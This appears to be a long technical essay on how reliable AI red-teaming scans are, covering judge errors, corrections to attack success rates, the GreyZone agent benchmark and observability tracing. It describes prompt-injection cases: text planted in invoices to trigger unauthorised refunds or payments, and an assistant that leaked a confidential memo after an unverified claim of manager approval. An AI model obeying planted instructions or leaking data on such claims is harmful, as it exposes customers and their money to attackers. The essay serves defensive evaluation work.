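In *When Scanners Lie*, Lidor Erez and colleagues at Fujitsu Research measured how much the choice of judge affects garak's results. They ran version 0.13.2 against models from Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI, using up to 100 prompts in each of 25 attack categories. Three runs per model produced about 23,000 replies. They scored every reply with both garak's own judges, which are mostly keyword and pattern matchers, and Grok-4.1, a language model given a general description of a successful attack.

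The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those categories. The disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

Disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in the 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. It agreed with garak's judges 72% of the time and with Grok 89%. They call this a rise in accuracy, but the figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, and the gain came from replacing garak's judges with Grok.

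Replacing all of garak's judges with Grok was unnecessary, because garak's did better in four categories and agreement peaked at 89.9% when Grok took over only 17. Using Grok throughout added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

The paper's first author checked GPT-5.2 by labelling 200 replies by hand, and agreed with it on 93%. GPT-5.2 had counted ten failed attacks as successes and missed four successful ones. The check is weak evidence for the results in any single category, because it covered an average of only eight replies in each of the 25 categories. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also make some of the same mistakes, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate.

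The ranking is probably still right despite these doubts. If GPT-5.2 is right 93% of the time overall, Grok's true accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 96%, and garak's judges could be anywhere from 65% to 79% accurate. Grok is more accurate throughout these ranges, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

Erez and colleagues also report that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way. They took the share of replies in a category on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drew it as an error bar on both sides of the ASR. They didn't observe a shift of that size, and the real shift is often smaller because opposite errors cancel out. If two judges disagree on 30% of replies, half in each direction, they produce the same ASR. Their results also imply a wider bar of about 40 points for prompts about controversial topics, where Grok and GPT-5.2 agreed only 59.5% of the time.

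### The 2024 comparison

Brokman and colleagues, an overlapping Fujitsu team, had already found large judge errors in 2024. They sent about 5,000 prompts from garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval to four models, then labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand. In the worst case, garak's judges had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks. garak reported an attack success rate of 23% for that test, with a margin of error of 26 points, so the range included zero.

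The language-model judges in PyRIT and Giskard looked more reliable than the pattern matchers in the other two toolkits. But some of the margins behind this ranking are hard to believe. One is 0.1% for a set of 20 PyRIT conversations, where a single wrong verdict would change the attack success rate by five percentage points.

The individual mistakes are easier to interpret:

- A Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model offered to write unethical content.
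- A garak rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon.
- A PyRIT judge saw a reply that contained both a refusal and the forbidden information, and decided that any refusal meant the attack had failed.
- A Giskard judge failed a clear refusal because it didn't tell the user how to report a problem.

Brokman and colleagues suggest that a toolkit shouldn't count as testing for a risk if its judge falls below a minimum accuracy for that risk. This rule would remove some of the ticks in a scan report.

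### Correcting for the judge's errors

The effect of a judge's errors on the ASR depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the true ASR, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *c* the share of failed attacks that it correctly counts as failures. The judge's total includes the real successes it recognises and the failures it mistakes for successes:

observed ASR = *s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

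Suppose a toolkit makes 1,000 attempts and 50 of them really succeed, so *p* is 5%. With *s* at 80%, the judge recognises 40 of the 50. With *c* at 90%, it also counts 95 of the 950 failures as successes. The scan therefore reports 135 successes, or 13.5%, and 95 of them are false. Most guardrail alarms are also false when attacks are rare.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

observed ASR = (*s* + *c* − 1) × *p* + (1 − *c*)

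and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed ASR + *c* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

In the example, this is (0.135 − 0.1) ÷ 0.7, or 5%.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language-model judges. *s* and *c* have to come from human-labelled replies, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains.

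### How accurate are language-model judges?

Replacing keyword rules with a language model doesn't guarantee a more reliable score. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four judges on the same 596 replies. Three people labelled each reply, and a majority of them judged about 45% of the replies harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the precision and recall that Gao reports.

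| Judge | Real successes recognised (*s*) | Failures recognised (*c*) | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% |

A developer who used Qwen2.5-3B would see a fairly safe system, while one who used the HarmBench classifier would see it fail more than half the time. The three low scorers are small general-purpose models, and Gao didn't tune their prompts, so a larger model with a better prompt should do better. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage because its developers built this set of replies to validate it.

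That classifier did much worse on other material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran several kinds of attack on four open models and used a judge called StrongREJECT to pick out the harmful replies. People labelled 6,642 of the replies it had flagged and found only 1,437 harmful. That is 22%, although the paper's text gives 78% for this group. Four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, scored a balanced selection of these replies and on average did little better than chance.

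The sample was unusually hard to judge because StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless reply in it as a successful attack. Nobody labelled the replies it had classified as harmless, so the study can't show how many successful attacks StrongREJECT missed.

A judge is also more likely to report a false success when an attack makes many attempts. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variations of a request. If a judge wrongly flags just 1% of harmless replies, it will probably report at least one success in 100 independent attempts, even if every reply is harmless. An attack can therefore look effective just because it makes many attempts.

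### When the correction is unsafe

The correction divides by *s* + *c* − 1, so it magnifies errors when that number is small. In the example, the divisor is 0.7, and an error of one percentage point in the observed ASR becomes 1.4 points in the corrected ASR. For Qwen2.5-3B in Gao's test, the divisor is about 0.05, so a one-point error becomes about 19 points. If the divisor is zero, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate.

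Even with a good judge, the corrected ASR is unreliable if the shop has only a rough idea of the judge's error rates. Suppose staff check 100 failed attacks and find that the judge got 90 right. The true value of *c* could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. With an observed ASR of 13.5%, the corrected ASR is about 10% if *c* is 94% and zero if *c* is 86.5%. If *c* is lower still, the formula gives a negative ASR. Estimating *c* to within two percentage points would take roughly 1,000 labelled failed attacks.

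Comparing two systems is riskier than measuring one, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Yet the scans report success rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the judge misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

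*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found conditions in which applying one correction to both systems made the comparison between them less accurate than using the raw scores. With biology exam questions, the corrected comparison ranked the weaker of two models higher, with high confidence. The judges were marking exam answers rather than attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

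The shop faces this problem whenever it changes its agent's model. Suppose the new model refuses refunds with a long, sympathetic explanation, and the judge misclassifies some of these refusals as promises. The ASR would rise even though the agent was no easier to attack. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each method of attack.

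If a scan reports an ASR of zero and its judge never raises false alarms, the corrected ASR is also zero, whatever the value of *s*. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, warns that a reported rate of 0% gives no information about the true rate without human labels. The judge in that study recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a judge recognises one in five real successes, 100 attempts with no reported success put the upper limit on the true ASR at about 15%, compared with 3% for a perfect judge.

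### What the toolkits have changed

PyRIT's developers now test its judges against human labels. Before that, they had noticed the judges' mistakes only anecdotally, according to *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026). Microsoft staff and outside specialists spent months writing and grading several hundred examples. PyRIT's scan reports now show the judge's measured errors beside the results if someone has tested that exact judge.

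The published errors are large. In an example from Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, a judge based on GPT-4o recognised 94% of successes, and the example's other figures imply that it recognised about 76% of failures. If those rates held in a scan of an agent with a true ASR of 5%, the scan would report about 28%. The rates may not hold, because many replies in a real scan are plain refusals, which are probably easier to judge than the labelled examples. Another GPT-4o judge missed 45% of successes.

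In PyRIT, where a reported success ends a multi-turn attack, a false alarm can also stop a conversation before it reaches a real weakness.

garak now prints a confidence interval with each ASR when it has at least 30 results. The software directory AppSec Santa dates this feature to version 0.14.1, which came after the version that Erez and colleagues tested. The interval allows for the judge's errors if garak's developers have measured them, and otherwise assumes a perfect judge, according to garak's *Reporting*. They haven't measured every judge, and some of the labels they use come from language models, as garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* acknowledges.

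An interval that assumes the judge makes no errors can be narrow and still miss the true success rate. For 135 apparent successes in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 11% to 16%, well above the true rate of 5% in the earlier example.

garak also reports the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in several tries. This is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it is more sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of failures and its errors are independent, five replies per prompt would make 41% of prompts look successful on a system that never fails. In garak's *FAQ*, the developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, and warn against comparing scores from different probes.

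### What users can do

The most useful check is to read some of the replies, including ones that the judge counted as failed attacks. Reading only the apparent successes reveals false alarms but not the attacks that the judge missed.

The shop could read all 29 apparent successes and a random 100 of the other 265 replies. Suppose 20 of the 29 are real, and staff find four missed successes among the 100. That suggests about 11 missed successes among the 265. The total would then be about 31, for an ASR of 10.4%. This is close to the original 9.9%, but nine of the 29 reported weaknesses were false and about 11 real ones were missed. Sampling error alone gives the ASR a range of roughly 8% to 16%. This method needs no division by *s* + *c* − 1, so it works even with a poor judge.

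Two people should label the replies separately, using a written definition of success. If they disagree about, for example, whether "I'll see what I can do" promises a refund, the definition needs work before anyone attributes scoring errors to the judge.

The shop should also keep the same judge from one scan to the next. Microsoft treats a judge with a different model, prompt or temperature (a setting that controls randomness) as a new judge with its own error rates. If the shop has to change judges, it can run the new one on the saved replies from the last scan. Any difference between the two scores comes from the change of judge.

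A published attack success rate (ASR) should come with the number of attempts and the definitions of an attempt and a success. It should also come with the judge's exact version, the judge's measured error rates and a range for the ASR that accounts for those errors. Different definitions and prompts can change an ASR by 50 percentage points or more, according to Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*.

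The shop can check the test system's log for refunds instead of relying on a judge. But a false promise appears only in the reply, so a person or a judge still has to read it.

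## How many real weaknesses do the toolkits find?

The GreyZone benchmark, published by Zhou and colleagues in November 2026, gave four toolkits 46 rules to try to make an agent break. It counted a success only when the application's own records showed a violation, much as a shop might check its refund log after a scan to see what its agent did. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 25.4% of their runs, and DeepTeam in 21.0%.

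### How GreyZone works

The benchmark uses ten open-source agent applications built by other developers, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a coding agent. Zhou and colleagues ran them on their own server and replaced some outside services, such as Gmail and the trading system, with controlled stand-ins.

Each of the 46 scenarios specifies the application's starting state, a rule the agent must uphold, a violation for the toolkit to cause and the parts of the application that the attacker can reach. An oracle then checks whether the violation occurred. In one scenario, which resembles the kettle shop's problem, an agent helps a merchant run an online shop. The attacker can plant text in invoices and notes, and the goal is to cause a refund that nobody authorised. The oracle checks for payments newly marked as refunded.

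Each toolkit could send up to ten messages per run when the attacker could talk to the agent, but had only one try when it had to plant text for the agent to read. Each toolkit ran every scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs. Singapore's National Research Foundation supported the work, and Zhou and colleagues received no company funding for it.

### Where the toolkits succeeded

The last two columns combine the results of all four toolkits.

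| Application | What the agent does | Scenarios | Scenarios with a success | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox Zero | Handles email | 3 | 3 | 24 of 36 |
| Clawith | Assists staff in group chats | 5 | 4 | 35 of 60 |
| Commonly | Assists teams | 6 | 4 | 42 of 72 |
| ZerePy | Posts on social media and sends cryptocurrency | 4 | 4 | 11 of 48 |
| Shopware | Buys goods or runs a shop | 5 | 1 | 12 of 60 |
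| Letta Code | Writes code | 3 | 1 | 6 of 36 |
| Alpaca | Trades shares | 6 | 1 | 4 of 72 |
| Banking Assistant | Answers account queries and pays bills | 2 | 0 | 0 of 24 |
| Smart Home | Controls household devices | 6 | 0 | 0 of 72 |
| kubectl-ai | Manages servers that run on Kubernetes | 6 | 0 | 0 of 72 |

Every toolkit succeeded in every run of seven easy scenarios, which account for 84 of the 134 successes. Four other scenarios each had one success in 12 runs. Some successes were partial. In the coding scenario, each successful run disclosed only one of four credentials.

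Together the toolkits succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. PyRIT and Dreadnode each covered 15, Promptfoo 14 and DeepTeam 12. Based on the published counts, one run of each of the four would have covered about 15 scenarios on average. PyRIT and Dreadnode each matched that alone in three runs, so repeating either one was about as useful as adding the other three.

Running the toolkits takes little time or money. The average run took from 68 seconds with Dreadnode to 133 seconds with Promptfoo. PyRIT used the least text, and at GPT-4.1 mini's prices its average run would cost between half a cent and two cents. Its 138 runs would cost less than $3 in total and take about four and a half hours, not counting the time to reset the applications or the cost of running the agents under attack. Most of a shop's expense would come from building a realistic test copy and writing the oracles.

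### A leak and a near miss

In one Clawith scenario, Promptfoo played an ordinary member of a company's group chat and asked the group's assistant for figures from a confidential negotiation memo. A second agent, which the assistant could contact but the member couldn't, held the memo. The assistant refused several times because the member had no authorisation. When Promptfoo claimed that a manager had approved the request, the assistant accepted the claim without checking it, obtained the figures from the second agent and posted them to the group.

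The second agent released the memo without information about who had requested it. An action-level control that passed on the requester's identity and checked it against a list of permitted readers could have stopped the leak, regardless of the assistant's judgment.

The main results list no successes for Promptfoo in this scenario, so the leak presumably happened in a separate run. Someone who saw only the three counted runs could have concluded that Promptfoo could not find this weakness.

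The oracle recorded no violations by the banking assistant, but the assistant came close to one. Promptfoo planted a note in an invoice, and in one run the assistant chose the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm the payment. No money moved because the test sent no reply, but a real customer in a hurry might have confirmed the payment.

A judge reading only the assistant's reply might have counted that run as a success. Zhou and colleagues recorded the toolkits' own verdicts separately from the oracles' findings, but they don't report how often the two disagreed. GreyZone therefore measures how often toolkits cause real violations, but not how many false ones they would report.

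### Why the failures are hard to interpret

No toolkit succeeded in the other 28 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues don't show that every scenario can be broken, so nobody knows how many real weaknesses there were. PyRIT found 83% of them if only the 18 scenarios with a success were breakable, and 33% if all 46 were. Having skilled people attack those 28 scenarios would narrow that range.

The toolkits also had only one try per run in the smart-home and Kubernetes scenarios, which all depend on planted text, so they couldn't adjust after a failure. A real attacker whose first planted message failed could often plant another. Zhou and colleagues themselves connected each toolkit to the applications, and a specialist who spent a week adapting PyRIT to one application might find more weaknesses with it.

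The models under attack were small and are no longer current. Eight applications used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini, and the trading and shopping applications used Claude Haiku 4.5. The same toolkits might succeed less often against an agent with a newer model. But GPT models also wrote the attacks, and Zhou and colleagues chose them partly because some newer models may refuse to do so. A stronger attacking model might succeed more often.

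### The case for agent-run red teaming

Dheekonda and two colleagues at Dreadnode, who argue that an agent can cut red teaming from weeks to hours, report a much higher attack success rate (ASR) for their company's product. Their agent launched 674 attacks on Meta's Llama 4 Scout in about three hours, using 68 harmful goals and without anyone writing code. They report an ASR of 85%.

The 85% figure matches the 573 "findings" divided by the 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks, or 59.5%, fully succeeded, and another 20 partly did. The other 152 findings must come from the 253 attacks that the same table lists as refusals. The number of findings rated low in severity is also 152. A buyer who read 85% as the rate at which the model fully complied would overestimate that rate by about 25 percentage points.

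Even 59.5% is more than twice Dreadnode's rate in GreyZone, but the tasks were very different. An attack on Llama 4 Scout only had to get the model to write something harmful, while an attack in GreyZone had to get an agent to break a rule inside a working application. The model that wrote the attacks on Llama 4 Scout also judged them, and no oracle checked the results.

The time saving is plausible, since choosing attacks and writing test code is slow. But Dheekonda and colleagues didn't measure how long specialists would take on the same task, and they acknowledge that they haven't compared their agent's choice of attacks with an expert's. They expect a full assessment to take days.

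### People and automated attackers

Some of the best evidence on human attackers comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its reply.

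Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants hadn't run out of weaknesses to find when the competition ended.

Automated attackers can now beat those results. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found more working attacks than the human participants did on scenarios from the same competition. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target. However, OpenAI was testing its own system, and training GPT-Red took as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that type. The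 results show what automation can achieve, but they provide little evidence about the toolkits in GreyZone.

An older comparison also favours automation. Dreadnode staff analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of its free website, where people try to extract secrets from protected chatbots. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

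Much of this gap may come from persistence, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Mulla and colleagues classified sessions partly by the number of attempts, initially labelling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. Users chose their own methods, so the more skilled ones may have been more likely to automate. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual sessions, and these mixed cases succeeded less often (63.1%) than the purely automated ones (76.9%).

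Comparisons like these are generally difficult because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, people in open competitions vary widely in skill and an automated attempt costs far less than a human one. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against prompt injection, seven specialists spent 144 hours attacking agents at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 worked against at least one model, so the cost was about $7 per strategy and $52 per success.

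People may still find things that software misses. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) concludes that human testers can use judgment to turn context into an attack, and that agents need detailed instructions about methods but can work with any interface. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) gives an example from conventional security testing, in which an agent that cost about $18 an hour reported a minor flaw in one system and moved on without finding a more serious one. The best human testers were more likely to keep looking after finding a first flaw.

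Model developers continue to pay for both. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, and the developer Reflection is helping to fund a three-week contest with large prizes for prompt injections, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The kettle shop could use a toolkit for most of its testing and hire a specialist for a day to test refunds and customer data, where a missed weakness would do the most harm.

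### What a clean scan shows

Suppose the shop fixes its agent, makes 300 new attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is close to 3 ÷ *n*. With 300 attempts it is about 1%, so a success rate above that would probably have produced at least one success.

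| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 99% |
| 12 | 22% | 94% |
| 100 | 3% | 61% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | less than 1% |

Each toolkit made only three attempts at each GreyZone scenario, which is too few to show much. The four toolkits failed in all 12 attempts at the unauthorised refund, but that result is still compatible with a success rate of 22%.

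The last column uses the rate at which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in the competition. An agent with that rate would pass a 300-attempt scan more than a fifth of the time, even though people broke Opus 4.5 in over a third of the scenarios.

Even if a clean scan puts the attack success rate below 1%, the shop could still face about ten successful attacks a year. It receives about 20 hostile emails a week, or 1,040 a year, and this estimate assumes they are as effective as the toolkit's attacks.

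The bound applies only to attacks like those in the scan, and it assumes that the judge or oracle misses nothing. In one of GreyZone's trading scenarios, each toolkit had to steer the agent into buying a particular asset. Promptfoo and DeepTeam failed in all six of their runs, while PyRIT and Dreadnode succeeded in four of six. A developer who used only Promptfoo would have had a clean result despite this weakness.

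### Why repeated runs matter

The result of a single attack attempt can be misleading. On Dreadnode's website, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried. Conversely, when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed against the model they had originally beaten.

Repeated testing also exposes failures on ordinary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture. Each question came in four versions, and the paper measured reliability as the chance that a model would answer all four correctly four times each. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the questions.

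Across all the models, about half of this shortfall came from prompts that a model never answered correctly, and half from prompts it answered correctly only some of the time. A tester who runs each prompt once can't tell the two apart. For a security test, the inconsistent cases are the dangerous ones, because an agent that usually refuses an improper refund will often pass a short scan, and an attacker can keep asking.

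Errors in Kelly and colleagues' results were concentrated in particular prompts, so repeated attempts weren't independent. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time, but the actual figure was much higher. Among the 12 most reliable models, when a question caused any errors, usually only one of its four versions was responsible. Repeating one wording would often have missed the problem, so the results support varying the wording as well as repeating it.

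This affects how the shop should count its 300 attempts. If they consist of 60 attacks sent five times each, they provide less evidence than 300 different attacks. A common correction from survey statistics is

effective attempts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of times the shop sends each attack and *r* is the correlation between the results, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 100, and the upper bound after a clean scan rises from 1% to 3%. If the results are always identical, they are worth only 60, and the bound is 5%.

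Repeating a test is still useful when an attack works only some of the time. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 automated attacks by AI models on conventional software with known flaws. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the software in 85% of runs, and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. A tester who ran GPT-4o-mini once would therefore have had a 44% chance of not fully exploiting the software, compared with about 9% after three independent runs. GPT-4o-mini also took a different route in almost every run, which could make it better at finding several weaknesses in the same system.

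With a fixed budget, the shop could begin with as many different attacks as it can and then repeat those that nearly succeeded. An attack that made the agent request an improper refund would be worth repeating, even though the refund function rejected the request.

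## What does an observability platform record?

A red-teaming scan uses made-up orders. Once real customers write in, the shop relies mostly on its own records to learn what its agent did. An observability platform stores each run as a trace, with one span for every step.

### How a run becomes a trace

Each span carries the trace's ID, its own ID and, unless it is the first, the ID of its parent, the step that started it. When the agent calls the refund function, the tracing software passes along the current IDs so that the new span can include its parent's ID. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) call this context propagation in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*. The platform uses the parent IDs to draw the run as a tree. If one service doesn't pass on the IDs, the steps after it end up in a separate tree, and a developer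 looking at the refund can't see which email led to it.

Most systems create spans through instrumentation, which is recording code inside the application. This code is typically a wrapper around a model or tool call that records the time before and after the call, copies some fields from the response and sends the span. Developers can write wrappers themselves or install a library that adds them. Writing such a library for each agent framework and keeping it working as the framework changes takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026).

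A proxy is less work for the shop. It sits between the agent and the model's provider and copies whatever passes through. It would capture the model's request for a $38 refund and, in the next prompt, the text that the refund function returned, but not what happened inside the function. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that records made at such boundaries contain less information about the agent, so someone has to match them to its steps afterwards. Few systems combine the two methods.

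Two more ways to collect this data became available in October 2026. Anthropic's platform began exporting traces itself, in a public beta, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026). OpenTelemetry released version 1.0 of a tool that records Linux applications from the operating system, without changes to their source code.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

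OpenTelemetry is an open standard, with free software, for recording what computer systems do and sending the records to any supplier's platform. Its older conventions covered web requests and database queries but not calls to agents (Greptime, 2026). The conventions for generative AI add spans for agents, model calls and tool calls, and give each field a standard name. Every span has a start time, duration and status.

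| Field | Example | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and provider | chat, openai | Yes |
| Model requested, and model that answered | gpt-4, gpt-4-0613 | Yes, if available |
| Tokens (pieces of text) in and out | 100, 180 | Yes |
| Why the model stopped | It finished, or it requested a tool | Yes |
| Type of error | timeout | Yes, if the step failed |
| Name of the tool | lookup_order | Yes |
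| Instructions, prompts and replies | The customer's email | No |
| Tool arguments and results | Order 4417, $38 | No |

The text in the last two rows is opt-in because it is often sensitive and large. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lets developers leave the content out, put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. It recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, since the company can then let engineers see timings but not customers' emails.

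The conventions aren't finished. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, they moved to their own repository in June 2026, are still labeled "Development", and had no official release there by 21 August. Libraries that adopted version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep the old names until a developer switches them, so two libraries in the same organization may label the same field differently. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that mismatched names show up as zeros on a dashboard, with no error message.

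### One refund, span by span

Here is the original cracked-kettle request as a trace, with content capture switched on. The timings are made up.

| Span | Time | What the record establishes | What it only reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run (parent of the rest) | 6.4 s | The run finished without raising an error | That the customer's problem is solved |
| Model call 1 | 1.8 s | The model received her email and asked to look up order 4417 | That the kettle arrived cracked |
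| Order lookup | 0.1 s | The lookup returned a price of $38 and a delivery on Saturday | That the courier really delivered it on Saturday |
| Model call 2 | 1.6 s | The model requested a $38 refund | Any reason that the model gave |
| Refund | 0.4 s | The function received the order number and amount, and returned "success" | That the money reached her |
| Model call 3 | 2.3 s | The wording of the reply | That the reply is true |

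The third column assumes that the recording code works and that nobody has altered the record.

"Success" may mean only that the payment company accepted the request. The payment could still fail that night, or the developers could have left the function in test mode. The shop has to check the payment company's records to find out whether the payment went through, which is what an oracle does in a test. Saving the payment's reference number on the refund span would make that check easy.

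With OpenTelemetry's defaults, the refund span would record little more than the tool's name, a duration of 0.4 seconds and the absence of an error. A legitimate refund would look the same as one that a hidden instruction in a PDF had redirected to a fraudster's account. Recording tool arguments would reveal the account number, if the agent passes it to the function.

A normal status doesn't show that a tool's answer was right, either. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke parts of five agent applications and recorded the results. A tool that failed outright left an error on its span. When they corrupted a tool's output instead, they relied on differences from a clean run of the same task to spot the fault. The shop has no clean run of a real customer's request to compare against, so a lookup that returned somebody else's order could pass unnoticed.

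Wang, Sun and colleagues found that agent logs also often lack the agent's reasoning and the permissions behind its actions. Some tools try to reconstruct the reasoning from the inputs and outputs, but the result is an inference and shouldn't appear in the trace as the agent's own reasoning. Permissions are easier to capture, because the shop's code can record on the refund span which rule allowed the payment and whether a member of staff approved it.

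### Alarms from thresholds

Nobody will read 10,000 traces a week, so the platform has to pick some out. The simplest alarm fires when a number crosses a limit. The shop might set an alert for when more than 2% of runs in an hour end in an error, when the slowest 5% of runs take over 15 seconds, or when a single run costs more than ten cents. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes standard measurements of duration and token use that the last two alerts could use. A limit on the day's total refunds would probably be more useful to the shop than any of these, but the shop's developers would have to add that total themselves.

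Cost limits depend on consistent token counts, but Holloran (2026) warns in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that these counts don't always mean the same thing. Many providers keep recently used text in a cache and charge less for reading it again. OpenTelemetry's count of input tokens should include cached ones, but some providers list them separately, so the library has to add them. If the kettle run used 6,000 input tokens, 4,500 of them cached, a library that didn't add them would record only 1,500 and understate the cost. Charging all 6,000 at full price would overstate it.

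An alarm for high values doesn't go off when data stops arriving, so a dashboard with no alarms may mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop also needs an alert for missing records.

### Drift

Sometimes no single run looks odd but the pattern over thousands of runs has changed. Drift measures compare recent traffic with a baseline period. A common one, borrowed from credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). Sort the traffic into categories, let *b* be a category's share in the baseline and *r* its recent share, and add up over all the categories:

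PSI = Σ (*r* − *b*) × ln(*r* ÷ *b*)

Suppose the shop sorts its emails by subject.

| Subject | Baseline share | This week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| Delivery | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Product questions | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.137 is worth checking. The cause may be harmless, such as people asking about a new kettle.

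Small samples can appear to drift by chance. With *k* categories, *n* recent emails and a much larger baseline, the average PSI when nothing has changed is roughly (*k* − 1) ÷ *n*. For ten categories and 100 emails, that is 0.09, just below the first limit, so a shop that ran this check daily on 100 emails would get many false alarms.

The choice of what to measure matters more than the formula. If the agent starts promising 60 days for returns instead of 30, the subjects of incoming emails stay the same, so their PSI is zero. Tracking the number of days mentioned in replies would reveal the change, but a shop would only track that if it had already thought of this mistake.

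### Judges and the 5% sample

A platform might catch the 60-day promise by having a language-model judge score replies against the returns policy. OpenTelemetry has a standard event for storing such a score with an explanation, though Wang points out that the standard doesn't produce the score. Live judges make the same sorts of errors as judges in red-teaming toolkits. They also read customers' messages, so an email can contain instructions aimed at the judge.

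Judging every run can cost as much as running the agent, so companies often score a random sample. If the sample is a share *s* of all runs and *k* runs contain a certain failure, then

chance of sampling at least one = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

For a 5% sample of the shop's 10,000 emails a week, the chances are:

| How common the failure is | Failures a week | Chance that a week's sample includes one | Time for a 95% chance |
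|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99% | Less than a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 40% | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 5% | 59 weeks |

A random sample is therefore good for measuring common problems but likely to miss rare ones. If a failure harms one customer a week, it would take more than a year to be fairly sure of sampling even one case.

These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge detects 80% of failures, the 40% figure falls to 34%. As with guardrails, most of the judge's alarms about rare failures will probably be false.

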